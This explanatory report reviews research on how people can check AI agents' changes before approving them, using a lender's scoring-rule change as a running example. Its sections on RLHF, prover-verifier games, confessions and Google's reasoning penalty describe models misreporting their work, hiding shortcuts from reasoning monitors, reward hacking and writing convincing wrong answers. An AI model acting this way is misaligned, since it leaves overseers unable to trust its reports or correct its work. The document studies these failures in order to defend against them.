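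The check marks may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's own reasoning, so an error in that reasoning could put a green check mark next to an unmet requirement. Participants also justified some wrong decisions by saying the agent's process seemed reasonable. In an earlier study by the same team, one participant believed a log in which the agent reported putting three items in a shopping cart, although the cart contained two.

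Vasconcelos et al. (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that explanations often fail to help because people weigh the effort of checking an AI system's answer against the benefit. An explanation that is as hard to check as the answer gives people no more reason to check, but one that makes checking easier should reduce their reliance on wrong answers.

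If the lender's agent writes that account age has become a weaker predictor of repayment, the manager would need repayment data and perhaps a statistician to confirm it. If the agent instead presents an applicant whose score falls from 40 to 30, the manager can confirm the change in seconds by adding up the points. An organisation should therefore ask agents for evidence that an approver can check easily, even if a longer explanation sounds more convincing.

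The evidence also has to be relevant to the likely fault. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent. In some tasks, the agent's code had a hidden fault but passed the checks provided, which participants knew covered only basic functions. They fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

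Many participants did some checking, but their checks were too general to reveal the fault. A manager who tries the new points on one typical applicant and gets a sensible score would make the same mistake. Participants who fixed the fault spent nearly twice as long on the task as those who didn't (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8). Participants also fixed more hidden faults in the second half of the session (51%, up from 28%), after they had seen how their earlier solutions turned out. This improvement may have come from the feedback or just from practice.

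### What reviewers accept as evidence

In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) also asked 239 people with code review experience what usually convinces them to approve a pull request. They compared the answers for pull requests written mainly by people with those for pull requests written mainly by AI.

| Main reason for approving | People's pull requests | AI's pull requests |
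|---|---|---|
| Reviewer can reason through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Explanation is convincing | 15.9% | 8.8% |

More reviewers said they ran or inspected tests to check complicated logic in AI's pull requests (65.0%) than in people's (52.1%). But they were less willing to treat passing tests as sufficient for AI's pull requests. One respondent wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code." A possible reason is that an agent that misunderstands the task can build the same misunderstanding into its tests.

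The survey also asked reviewers what they do when part of a change is probably fine but they can't verify it in time. If an AI wrote the pull request, 43.9% said they would block the change until someone resolved the doubt, compared with 19.4% if a person did.

These survey answers describe what reviewers say they do. Many pull requests by agents on GitHub have no recorded human review, so practice is probably less strict than the answers suggest, though the survey and the GitHub studies covered different groups of people. The answers are still a sensible standard for the lender. Its manager could reason through the critical cases if the agent listed the four groups whose outcomes change.

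### A second AI model as reviewer

An organisation could also have another AI model check the agent's work. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models on 90 changes that agents had made to Django, a framework for building websites. All the changes had passed a standard set of tests, but stricter tests and a later check showed that 55 were wrong. Each model reviewed every change at low, medium and high effort, and could write and run its own tests.

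The reviewers accepted fewer wrong changes at higher effort. Opus, the largest model, accepted 67% of the wrong changes at low effort and 45% at high effort, which was the lowest rate for any combination of model and effort. Haiku, the smallest, went from 78% to 51%. When the reviewers rejected a wrong change, they usually named the actual fault.

False alarms were less common, with the models rejecting correct changes in 27 of 315 reviews (about 9%) across all settings. Most of their objections in these reviews were to behaviour that the official fix shares. Each review cost about nine US cents with Opus and half a cent with Haiku.

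The models may have done better than these figures suggest. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter tests checked. The sample also included only changes that had already passed one set of tests, so it left out obvious mistakes. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose software uses AI reviewers in this way, though the results are not favourable to it.

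An AI reviewer adds less protection when it misses the same harmful changes as the human approver. Suppose the AI misses 45% of harmful changes and the lender's manager misses 40%. If their mistakes are unrelated, 18% of harmful changes get past both (0.45 × 0.40). If the AI misses everything the manager misses, 40% get past both, and the AI adds no protection.

The same problem arises when an AI reviews the agent's change. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that two models from the same family share much of their training and therefore their blind spots. Without an independent statement of what the change should do, the reviewer can only check whether the agent's work is consistent with itself. A reviewer given only the lender's new points table and the agent's summary would find that they agreed. It would also need the current rule and the manager's instruction to notice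 the extra refusals and question the 900 new approvals.

Having a different model review the agent's work may catch more errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that one AI model had written. Two separate reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A small model from another company did no better than the original model. Song also cites research in which two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

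AI reviewers seem to do worst on questions of judgement. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) tested three AI reviewers on instruction files for coding agents. These files tell agents how to behave, so they resemble configuration more than program code does. Human reviewers had raised 1,912 concerns about them. The AI reviewers found 5% to 7% of the concerns that a model could verify, such as outdated facts, and at most 2.2% in the category that depended most on judgement. The people who had proposed the changes acted on 71% of the concerns that all three AI reviewers missed, so many of those concerns mattered to them. An AI reviewer might also miss the lender's promise that a person will read every long-standing customer's application, especially if nobody had written it down.

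Access to the agent's work record helps reviewers a little. In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave AI reviewers the full record of how an agent had made a change, including its messages and test results. The reviewers found 25.9% of known problems, up from 23.0% without the record, and 30.4% when the researchers organised the record and linked it to evidence. These percentages are approximate because the AI model that did the reviewing had also compiled the list of known problems, by comparing the agents' work with reference solutions.

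The record was useful partly because it contained claims to test. In one case, an agent wrote that developers' own rules for converting data would still apply after its change. The reviewer created such a rule, ran the new code and found that the code ignored it. An approver could likewise use the agent's summary as a list of things to check. *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) proposes an experiment to test whether work records help human reviewers, measuring how often they approve incorrect changes.

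Reading an AI review doesn't necessarily help a person find more of the serious faults. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which AI reviews drew expert developers' attention to particular issues. The experts found a larger number of minor problems but not of severe ones, and they saved no time.

Some organisations use AI reviewers without letting them approve changes. According to Manji, Anthropic's review agents comment on nearly every internal pull request but do not approve any, and one engineer at the London startup checked the review agents' findings before deciding what to post. The lender could likewise ask its AI reviewer for the applicants most likely to lose out rather than a verdict. If the reviewer listed the applicant with the four-year-old account, the manager could confirm the lost review from the points table, whereas checking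 a verdict of "no problems found" would mean repeating the whole comparison.

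## Training agents to produce changes that people can check

The lender can ask its agent to list the applicants who would lose out under a new rule, but someone has to think of asking. A developer could instead train the agent to include the list in every hand-over, meaning the finished change and everything the approver is given to judge it by.

Developers often train agents by trial and error. The agent attempts a task many times, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The agent's final behaviour depends heavily on what the score measures.

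### Rewarding approval and rewarding review

A reviewable change comes in a form that lets the approver find its faults in the time available. It therefore raises the chance that a busy approver accepts good changes and refuses bad ones. Training an agent to win approval is a different target:

approval target = P(accept)

review target = B × P(good and accept) − H × P(bad and accept)

P(accept) is the probability that the approver accepts a change within the time limit. P(good and accept) is the probability that the change is good and the approver accepts it, and P(bad and accept) is the same for a bad change. B is the benefit when a good change takes effect, and H is the harm when a bad one does. A refused change counts as zero.

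Suppose 20 of an agent's 100 changes are bad, and a bad change does five times as much harm as a good one does good (B = 1 and H = 5). The agent could present these changes in two ways:

| | Persuasive hand-over | Checkable hand-over |
|---|---|---|
| Good changes accepted, out of 80 | 78 | 76 |
| Bad changes accepted, out of 20 | 18 | 4 |
| Approval target | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Review target | −0.12 | 0.56 |

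Training on approval would favour the persuasive hand-over, even though the lender would do better to refuse every change than to use it.

Mitchell and colleagues warned that training on approvals could teach agents to write summaries that discourage questions. This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Automatic graders can have the same effect. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a grader rewards the report instead of the work if it credits an agent's stated accomplishments without examining the records.

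We propose penalizing an agent during training for each case whose outcome changes in a way nobody requested. The lender's change would receive a large penalty because 1,000 applicants lose a review, while an agent that sorted 900 branch addresses would receive none. This would be better than rewarding short diffs, which would discourage agents from tidying up things nobody asked about, but the lender's harmful diff is already short and changes only two numbers.

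### What happened when models learned from approval

Many developers train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to get higher predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers more convincing.

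They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. For the story questions, they used two versions of the rating model, one trained on general preferences between chatbot answers and one on judgements of this task. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because their evaluators usually wrote only two or three simple tests of their own.

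35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each story question and ten for each program.

| Task | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general ratings | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
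| Stories, task ratings | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training hardly made the answers more correct. The trained models' wrong answers came with more plausible invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The faulty programs they wrote were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. These evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness doesn't explain their mistakes.

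The story results are now in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked enough information to answer the question. The rating models never saw the stories. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, used a newer model and made some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training instead of stagnating.

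They repeated only the version with general ratings, and they used no human evaluators. The programming task also had shortened inputs, but they would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect there. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that this experiment shows how strong the incentive is in ordinary training.

In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues say that shortened inputs are common in popular training software. They withheld the stories from the rating model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source.

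The experiment is weak evidence that RLHF makes models mislead people by default, but better evidence of what can happen when the judge can't see the facts. The lender's manager is in a similar position when approving a change from a summary without seeing any applicants. Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness, and these models' errors misled people far less often.

Chandna and colleagues also distinguish paid raters from ordinary users, and say that feedback from ordinary users has already led to misleading behaviour in real products. A manager who clicks Confirm is an ordinary user, so a developer who trained an agent on those clicks would be using the riskier kind of feedback.

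### Prover-verifier games

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to train a model whose work is easy to check. They used school maths problems with known answers and two AI models. The larger one, the prover, writes solutions, and the smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. Each round has three steps:

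1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the original prover and from earlier rounds.
2. The prover trains in two roles, which it gets through different instructions. In the helpful role, it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it should write incorrect ones that do.
3. The new solutions join the verifier's examples, and both models start the next round from their original state.

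The sneaky role gives the verifier practice with well-disguised mistakes. As the verifier improves, the helpful prover has to write solutions that are hard to imitate with incorrect ones.

The reward compares several solutions to the same problem. *V* is a solution's score from the verifier minus the average score:

- if *V* is above zero, the reward is *V* for a solution that fits the role and −*V* for one that doesn't;
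- otherwise, the reward is −1.

Suppose four solutions in the helpful role score 5, 3, 1 and −1, so the average is 2. If the first solution is correct, its reward is 5 − 2 = 3. If it is wrong, its reward is −3, the lowest of the four. This reward therefore penalizes the helpful prover more for a convincing mistake than for an unconvincing one, whereas training on approval would reward the convincing mistake most.

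Paid human checkers then had 45 seconds to judge each solution. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only to get the right answer, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and the checkers became slower and less accurate. In the game, by contrast, the checkers became faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions over successive rounds. By the end, those solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and more often correct. The checkers got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

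The game worked when the verifier had used roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computing power in training. A much smaller verifier made training unstable, and one as large as the prover didn't become more robust. When Kirchner and colleagues dropped the roles and rewarded only the verifier's score, they found no significant improvement in human accuracy, but this result also came from a flawed pilot.

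The prover trained in the game was easier to check but less accurate, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. It solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the prover trained only on correctness, according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026).

Kim and Lee tried to avoid this loss of accuracy by splitting the work between two models. The solver learns only to find correct answers. The translator then rewrites each solution so that a verifier can check it, and must keep the solver's answer. In their experiment with small models, the solver got 57.0% of the problems right and the translated solutions 56.9%, while a prover trained in the original way got 22.3%. They add that this prover had no room to reason before writing its solution, which may explain part of the gap. The translations became shorter and better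 organised, but no human checkers tested them.

A lender could use the same split, with one model choosing the weights and another writing the hand-over without being able to change them. The second model might learn to make bad rules look good. In Kim and Lee's version, training doesn't encourage this, because a translation of a wrong answer loses reward if the verifier finds it unusually convincing. But that requires someone to know which answers are wrong.

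### Knowing which changes are good

Unlike a maths problem, a lending rule may have no agreed right answer, because it can suit the credit team and annoy the complaints team. Someone has to decide which changes count as good before anyone can train an agent on the review target.

Software can settle part of this if the lender writes a formal condition that nobody who now gets a manual review may get an automatic refusal. A solver would then reject the agent's rule because it would automatically refuse applicants who have only an old account. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes training a model with rewards from a program verifier, which is software that checks code against a formal statement of what the code should do. The share of unseen tasks the model solved rose from 66.1% to 93.5% on one benchmark and from 56.3% to 100% on another. The training also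 included an integrity audit that could overrule the verifier.

The verifier can only enforce conditions that someone has written down. Checking "no riskier approvals" requires repayment data, and a promise to long-standing customers may exist only in a manager's memory. An agent trained only on the formal condition could satisfy it and still break the promise.

The tests used to train an agent also need to be checked. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) points out that an agent learns to repeat bad work if a test passes it, and is penalized for good work if a test fails it. The paper's method keeps a test only if it fails on the faulty version of a program and passes on the repaired one. A lender could likewise require each automatic check to reject a rule with a known fault and accept the corrected rule.

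### Rewarding honest reports

An agent could also learn to report its own faults. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a second output, the confession, in which the model reports whether it followed its instructions. A grader scores the confession only for honesty. If the model cheated on a test, admitting it raises the reward for the confession without lowering the reward for the main answer.

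OpenAI tried this with GPT-5, a 2025 model, during otherwise ordinary training. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the model trained on confessions 25% of the time. The OpenAI researchers, quoted in Willison (2026), compare the method to an "anonymous tip line" where the model can turn itself in and still keep what it gained.

Keeping the two rewards separate seems to matter. *HACKTRACE* (2026) used signals from a model's self-reports as a penalty while the model learned to write code. With longer training, the model in some runs stopped writing any solutions, including honest ones. This didn't happen when the researchers refitted the detector on more complete labels, so it is a warning rather than a general result.

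In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents to call a reporting tool whenever they covertly misbehaved. The share of attacks that succeeded undetected fell from 56% to 6% for GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. The researchers had instructed the misbehaviour used in training, but the agents also reported some misbehaviour that nobody had instructed.

These methods help most when the agent has some sign that it did something wrong. OpenAI found that models were more likely to leave out a violation when they were confused than when they had broken the rules intentionally. The lender's agent might regard the extra refusals as an acceptable way to shorten the queue, and then it would have nothing to confess. The approver is more likely to find faults like this if the agent has to list every changed outcome, including the ones it thinks are fine.

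Models may also write many misleading reports without planning to mislead. *Why do models task game* found that models' reasoning before they misrepresented their work was often as bland as "Let me summarize what I've done." Software that monitors reasoning for signs of deception would find none in these cases.

Asking the agent a follow-up question is a poor substitute for training it to report honestly. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model may treat a person's challenge as evidence that its answer was wrong, and abandon a correct answer. If the manager asks "Are you sure?" and the agent withdraws its figure, the manager still doesn't know whether the figure was wrong. Asking for the list of affected applicants is more useful because the manager can check it.

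### The penalty on written reasoning at Google

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that penalized shortcuts, which are ways of getting a high score without properly doing the task, such as exploiting a weak test. The penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

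According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the model was cheating much less.

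If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the penalty would have left Google with more shortcuts and less information about them. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there would have been 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned.

In a comparable run that didn't penalise the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout, so the penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning them. The run was small and wasn't part of training any released model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

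A model's reasoning can also become misleading without such a penalty. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that some models learned to cheat on tasks while their reasoning described solving them properly. This happened when training included a penalty for drifting too far from the original model's behaviour.

A hand-over isn't the same as reasoning, but a developer could make the same mistake with it. Suppose the developer lowers the agent's score whenever a hand-over mentions extra refusals, hoping to get rules that refuse fewer people. The agent can raise its score by finding better weights, but it is easier to leave the extra refusals out of the hand-over.

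OpenAI deliberately caused a similar problem by using a judge that was bad at counting to train a model to write sentences of prescribed lengths. The model learned to put "(12)" beside a sentence that was supposed to have 12 words, whatever its real length. An agent could similarly learn to add a green "No side effects" label to a change whether or not it has side effects.

A developer should therefore base any penalty for harmful outcomes on what the software detects when it runs the new rule, never on the agent's disclosure of them. The developer should score the hand-over by how well it matches those results. None of the experiments above tested this proposal on business rules.

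### What the lender's agent should hand over

The proposed hand-over has six parts. With the figures from the invented month of 10,000 applications, it could look like this:

| Part | What the hand-over contains | How the manager can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Request restated | Cut the review queue by a quarter without approving riskier applicants. The request doesn't mention refusals. | Compare it with the original message |
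| One purpose | Two weights change, both to shorten the queue. Nothing else changes. | Read the diff |
| Swap set | Review → declined: 1,000. Review → approved: 900. Approved → review: 400. Declined → review: 300. | Add up the points for one applicant in each group |
| Known dependants | The fraud team's workflow skips the identity check at 60 points. Another 1,100 applicants would skip it. | Open the workflow or ask the fraud team |
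| Untested cases | The lender has no repayment records for 300 of the 900 new approvals. Nobody has compared the effects on women and men. | Look up the 300 in the loan records |
| Way to undo it | Restore the old weights of 40 and 20. This doesn't withdraw letters already sent. | Restore them in a test copy |

The restated request should include anything the manager still has to decide. Here, the manager has to decide whether applicants may lose a manual review, because the points table can shorten the queue only by automatically approving or refusing people whose files staff now read.

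A change with one purpose can edit more than one number. The two weights belong in the same change because their effects on some applicants cancel out. Raising the fraud team's limit from 60 to 70 would be a separate change with its own approver.

Ordinary software should fill in the numbers. The agent would still have to interpret the request, search for dependants and recognise what the tests didn't cover. Training matters most for these tasks because a simple program can't do them.

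One possible training signal is how well a reader can predict what the rule does from the hand-over. A second model would receive only the hand-over and predict the outcomes for some sample applicants. The software would then run the rule on those applicants and score the predictions. The agent's original summary would score badly because nobody could infer from it that the rule refuses an applicant with only an old account. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich ran a related test on coding agents' reports and found that a reader with only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the logged actions.

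Given this hand-over, the manager would probably refuse the change. A refusal would count as a failure under the approval target, even though it would be the best result the lender could get from this change.

### Agent Gym

Some of these parts need no training because software can enforce them. *Agent Gym* (Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Cloud system that lets experts correct an agent's decisions by adding business rules. The published version processes invoices.

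An expert looks at a decision that seems wrong and explains the problem in ordinary language. A language model turns the explanation into a candidate rule with exact conditions, such as a supplier's name and a range of amounts. The software then runs these checks:

1. It checks that the rule has a valid format.
2. It confirms that the rule matches the invoice the expert was looking at. If it doesn't, the language model broadens the conditions.
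3. It tries the rule on a sample of other invoices. If the rule matches any by mistake, the language model narrows the conditions.

The cycle can run up to three times. If unintended matches remain, the expert sees the rule with a warning. The software also checks for conflicts with existing rules, such as two rules with the same priority in the same area, and backs up all rules before saving a new one. A person must approve each rule before it takes effect, and Omran and colleagues suggest a second approval from a senior manager in some cases.

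The checks run as program code, so the language model can't skip them. An instruction to "always test the rule first" would give no such assurance. For a lender, this is the strongest reason to use software wherever it can do the job. The six parts of the hand-over divide as follows:

| Part | What Agent Gym's software enforces | What training or people would have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Request restated | Nothing | A correct reading of what the expert meant |
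| One purpose | A valid format | A decision about what belongs in the change |
| Swap set | A count of unintended matches in the sample | The new outcome for each match, and cases outside the sample |
| Known dependants | A search for conflicts with other correction rules | Effects on workflows outside the rule base |
| Untested cases | A warning if unintended matches remain | Recognition of what the sample lacks |
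| Way to undo it | A backup before every change | A plan for decisions already made |

The loop checks that a rule has a valid format, matches the right invoice and matches nothing else in the sample. A rule can pass these checks and still express a bad policy, so the loop does not guarantee that a rule is correct, although Omran and colleagues say it does.

The narrowing step also weakens the sample as evidence. Suppose a rule wrongly matches three other invoices, and the language model adds conditions until it matches none of them. Because the model adjusted the rule to fit that sample, the lack of wrong matches is a poor guide to how the rule will handle next month's invoices. The rule may also have become so narrow that it misses cases the expert wanted to include. A lender could reduce both problems by testing the final rule on a second sample that the model hasn't used.

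Omran and colleagues tested the software's components but report no experiment on whether experts made better decisions with it. They also acknowledge that they have tried the software in only one field.

### A test with planted faults

No study described here has measured whether this kind of training helps people approve business rules. The experiment proposed below could test this.

A team would prepare 20 rule changes and plant a fault in four of them. The faults might be a mistyped threshold, an unwanted group of refusals, a side effect in another workflow and a false claim in the agent's report. Most of the changes should be harmless, because people search differently when half of what they see is faulty.

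The same agent would write a hand-over for every change, once before the new training and once after it, without altering the changes. Otherwise nobody could tell whether the approvers had become better at finding faults or the agent had simply made fewer. The false claim would have to go into both versions. The researchers would randomly assign each approver to one set, allow ten minutes per change and record three results:

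detection rate = faulty changes refused for the right reason ÷ faulty changes shown

false refusal rate = harmless changes refused ÷ harmless changes shown

time = median minutes per decision

A refusal would count as a detection only if the approver named the fault. Otherwise, someone who refused every change would have a perfect detection rate. The researchers would report the rate separately for each kind of fault, because a large gain on mistyped thresholds could hide a lack of progress on side effects.

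Each group of 60 approvers would make 240 judgements of faulty changes. If the detection rates were around 50%, the estimated difference between the groups would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, or more if some approvers were much better than others. Each person would need up to three hours and 20 minutes, so a lender probably couldn't run the experiment alone, but a company that sells agents could.

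A third group of approvers would get hand-overs from an agent told to make the faulty changes look as good as possible, like the sneaky prover. If these approvers missed far more faults, the hand-over format would offer little protection against an agent that had learned to persuade.

The developer should also reserve some kinds of planted fault for the test. An agent trained on mistyped thresholds and lost reviews may learn to report only those, and the lender needs to know whether it will also report a fault that nobody thought to include in training.

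## Trial, staged release and rollback after approval

Even a good hand-over leaves questions that nobody can answer until the new rule is in use. The lender can't know, for example, whether the 300 applicants it never lent to would have repaid. The manager could approve a limited trial first and decide about full installation later.

The manager needs to know whether the rule is right before a final installation, but before a trial it may be enough to know how much harm the rule could do, how soon anyone would notice, and whether the lender could undo it. The approval can then state the share of applicants the trial covers, its end date, the results that would stop it, and who has the power to stop it.

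### Shadow running, staged release and rollback

In shadow running, the new rule scores real applications as they arrive, but the lender doesn't use those scores to make decisions. It records them and compares the results with the old rule's decisions. This produces a swap set without affecting applicants, as replay on past cases does. Because the applicants are current, the lender can also ask them for facts missing from its old records, such as their rent.

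A staged release applies a change to a small share of cases first, then to more if nothing goes wrong. The lender might use the new rule for 1% of applications, then 10%, then all of them. Software should pick the applications at random, because a trial on hand-picked, straightforward ones would make the rule look better than it is.

Rollback means restoring the earlier version, in this case the old weights, and it gets harder when other changes have followed. In *AI in SRE*, a paper on how Google uses AI to keep its systems running, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues warn that returning to the last good version can also remove fixes made since then. If the lender restored its whole configuration from before the trial, it might delete a correction the fraud team had made in the meantime.

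Someone also has to decide when to widen a staged release. If software does this automatically whenever certain measurements look normal, the decision depends on those measurements instead of the approver's judgment. Complaint counts would be a poor measurement for the lender, since refused applicants don't know they lost a review.

### The lender's exposure at 1% and 100%

A rough formula shows how much harm a faulty rule does before anyone notices:

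harm ≈ cases per hour × share exposed × harm per case × hours until detection

The lender receives 500 applications in an eight-hour day, or 62.5 an hour. One applicant in ten would lose a manual review and get a refusal, so the average harm per case is 0.1 lost reviews. Suppose the lender notices after five working days, or 40 hours:

100% exposure: 62.5 × 1 × 0.1 × 40 = 250 lost reviews

1% exposure: 62.5 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 40 = 2.5 lost reviews

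Going by the lender's past decisions, staff would have lent to about 88 of the 250 people.

The trial does a hundredth of the harm of a full release only if the lender notices the fault equally quickly. At 1% exposure, the new rule handles five applications a day and one person loses a review every two days, which is very hard to spot in the lender's totals. If nobody notices until 250 people have lost a review, the total harm is the same, but it takes five working days in a full release and 500, or about two years, in the trial.

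A small trial therefore protects applicants only if someone looks at individual cases, or if the fault is obvious from the first few. Shadow running avoids this problem because the new rule scores all 500 applications. The record would show about 50 extra refusals on the first day, but no applicant would receive a letter because of them.

The formula also leaves out the time it takes to undo the change after someone notices, which the lender should add to the hours.

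### What trials miss

Loan defaults can take months or years to appear. In a month at 1% exposure, the new rule would approve about nine of the 900 applicants whose files staff now read. The chance that all nine repay is 63% if 5% of such borrowers default, and 39% if 10% do, so the lender would learn little even after waiting for the results. A larger trial would reveal more, and may be the only way to learn about people the lender has always turned away, but it could leave some of them with debts they can't afford.

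The same thing happens with software features. Rydberg (2026) points out in *When AI writes the code, who decides what ships?* that code bugs show up within hours, while a feature that drives users away can go undetected for weeks or months, and is detected only if someone is measuring.

Trials can also miss rare cases. If a combination of facts occurs once in 1,000 applications, a month at 1% exposure has only about a 10% chance of including it. The faulty code behind Google Cloud's 2025 outage had gone through a staged release without causing trouble, because nothing triggered it during the release.

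Shadow running can also miss effects on other workflows. The lender records the new scores without sending them to other workflows, so the fraud team's workflow keeps using the old ones. The manager would not see any skipped identity checks unless the lender also ran a shadow copy of that workflow.

Some actions taken under a new configuration can't be undone. An applicant who is refused a loan on Monday may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate by Friday, and restoring the old weights doesn't cancel that second loan.

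The lender could avoid some of this by delaying the irreversible step. During the trial, it could hold any refusal that replaces a manual review until a staff member has read the file. That would add one file every two days at 1% exposure but 50 a day at full exposure, which is much of the work the change was supposed to save.

### Risk tiers at AWS

An organisation with hundreds of changes can't trial each one carefully. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that sending every agent action to a person produces rubber-stamp approvals. It recommends risk-tiered approval, in which the amount of human review depends on the possible harm. Under this scheme, agents can read data without approval, but need one reviewer for low-risk edits and stricter approval for financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders.

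AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* applies the same idea to changes in the agents themselves.

| Risk | Examples of changes | What AWS recommends before release |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Minor wording of the agent's instructions, logging settings | Automatic tests |
| Medium | Connections to new tools, model settings | Automatic tests and peer review |
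| High | More autonomy, a different model, changes to safety limits | Automatic tests and approval by several people, including a technical lead and a business owner |

The tests run before review, so reviewers don't spend time on changes that fail them. AWS also recommends rolling back automatically when quality falls below a set level and testing the rollback procedure every quarter.

AWS advises against letting a language model assign the tier if it reads the same untrusted content as the agent, because hidden instructions could cause it to mark a dangerous request as safe. It recommends fixed rules instead. But a fixed rule that counted edited settings would put the lender's change in the lowest tier, because it edits only two weights. A better rule would use the swap set and assign the highest tier to any change that turns a manual review into a refusal.

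A mistake in the risk tier matters more if nobody answers an approval request. AWS says the safe fallback for an agent's actions is typically to block them, but it allows automatic approval after a delay for low-risk changes to an agent. At a lender with that policy, a rule wrongly classified as low-risk could take effect because the manager was on holiday.

### Autonomy levels at Google

Google grades the agents that help run its live systems from level 0, where people do nearly everything, to level 4, where an agent handles a whole incident. At level 2, an agent can carry out a fix only after a person approves it. At level 3, it acts alone in well-defined situations. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, Google's AI Operator, which responds to alerts, works at level 2 for critical operations and level 3 for minor incidents.

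An agent must match expert-verified answers on past incidents before it gets more autonomy, and it can lose that autonomy at any time. A separate program runs safety checks on each proposed action, including a dry run, which predicts the outcome without changing anything. If the risk looks unusually high, the program sends the action to a person for approval. Engineers also have a "red button" that pauses every agent.

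AWS and Google are each describing their own recommended practice, and AWS gives no results. Google reports that AI-generated suggestions about the cause of an incident cut the average time to contain it by 10%, and that AI-assembled dashboards cut it by about 44% for the incidents they support. But these figures are for tools that help human engineers investigate. AI Operator has worked on thousands of incidents, but the paper gives no error rate for the fixes AI Operator made without approval.

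Operations work also gives quicker feedback than lending. After a fix, AI Operator waits and checks whether the alert clears, whereas a lender gets no such signal after wrongly refusing someone.

### Does outside approval reduce failures?

DORA (2019), a research programme on how organisations build and release software, surveyed almost 1,000 people who work in or near technology to test whether formal approval makes changes safer. Those whose organisations required an external board or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. It did find support for the idea that extra approvals slow releases, which leads to larger batches of changes and more failures.

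This doesn't prove that the approvals caused the problems. DORA surveyed everyone at one point in time, and DORA itself reports that organisations often add approvals after releases go wrong, so the failures may have come first. "Low performer" is also partly a measure of speed, since DORA grouped respondents by how often and how quickly they released software as well as by failures and recovery time. A slow approval board would count against an organisation even if it caught every fault. DORA also recruited people through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts, so the sample probably leans towards organisations already familiar with the methods it favours.

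The finding about failed changes is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on speed. If boards prevented many failures, a survey like this should have had some chance of detecting the effect. DORA still supports approval before release, but recommends that it come from a colleague on the same team and be backed by automated tests. In its current guidance, DORA also warns that people far removed from a change may not understand its implications, and recommends extra scrutiny for high-risk changes.

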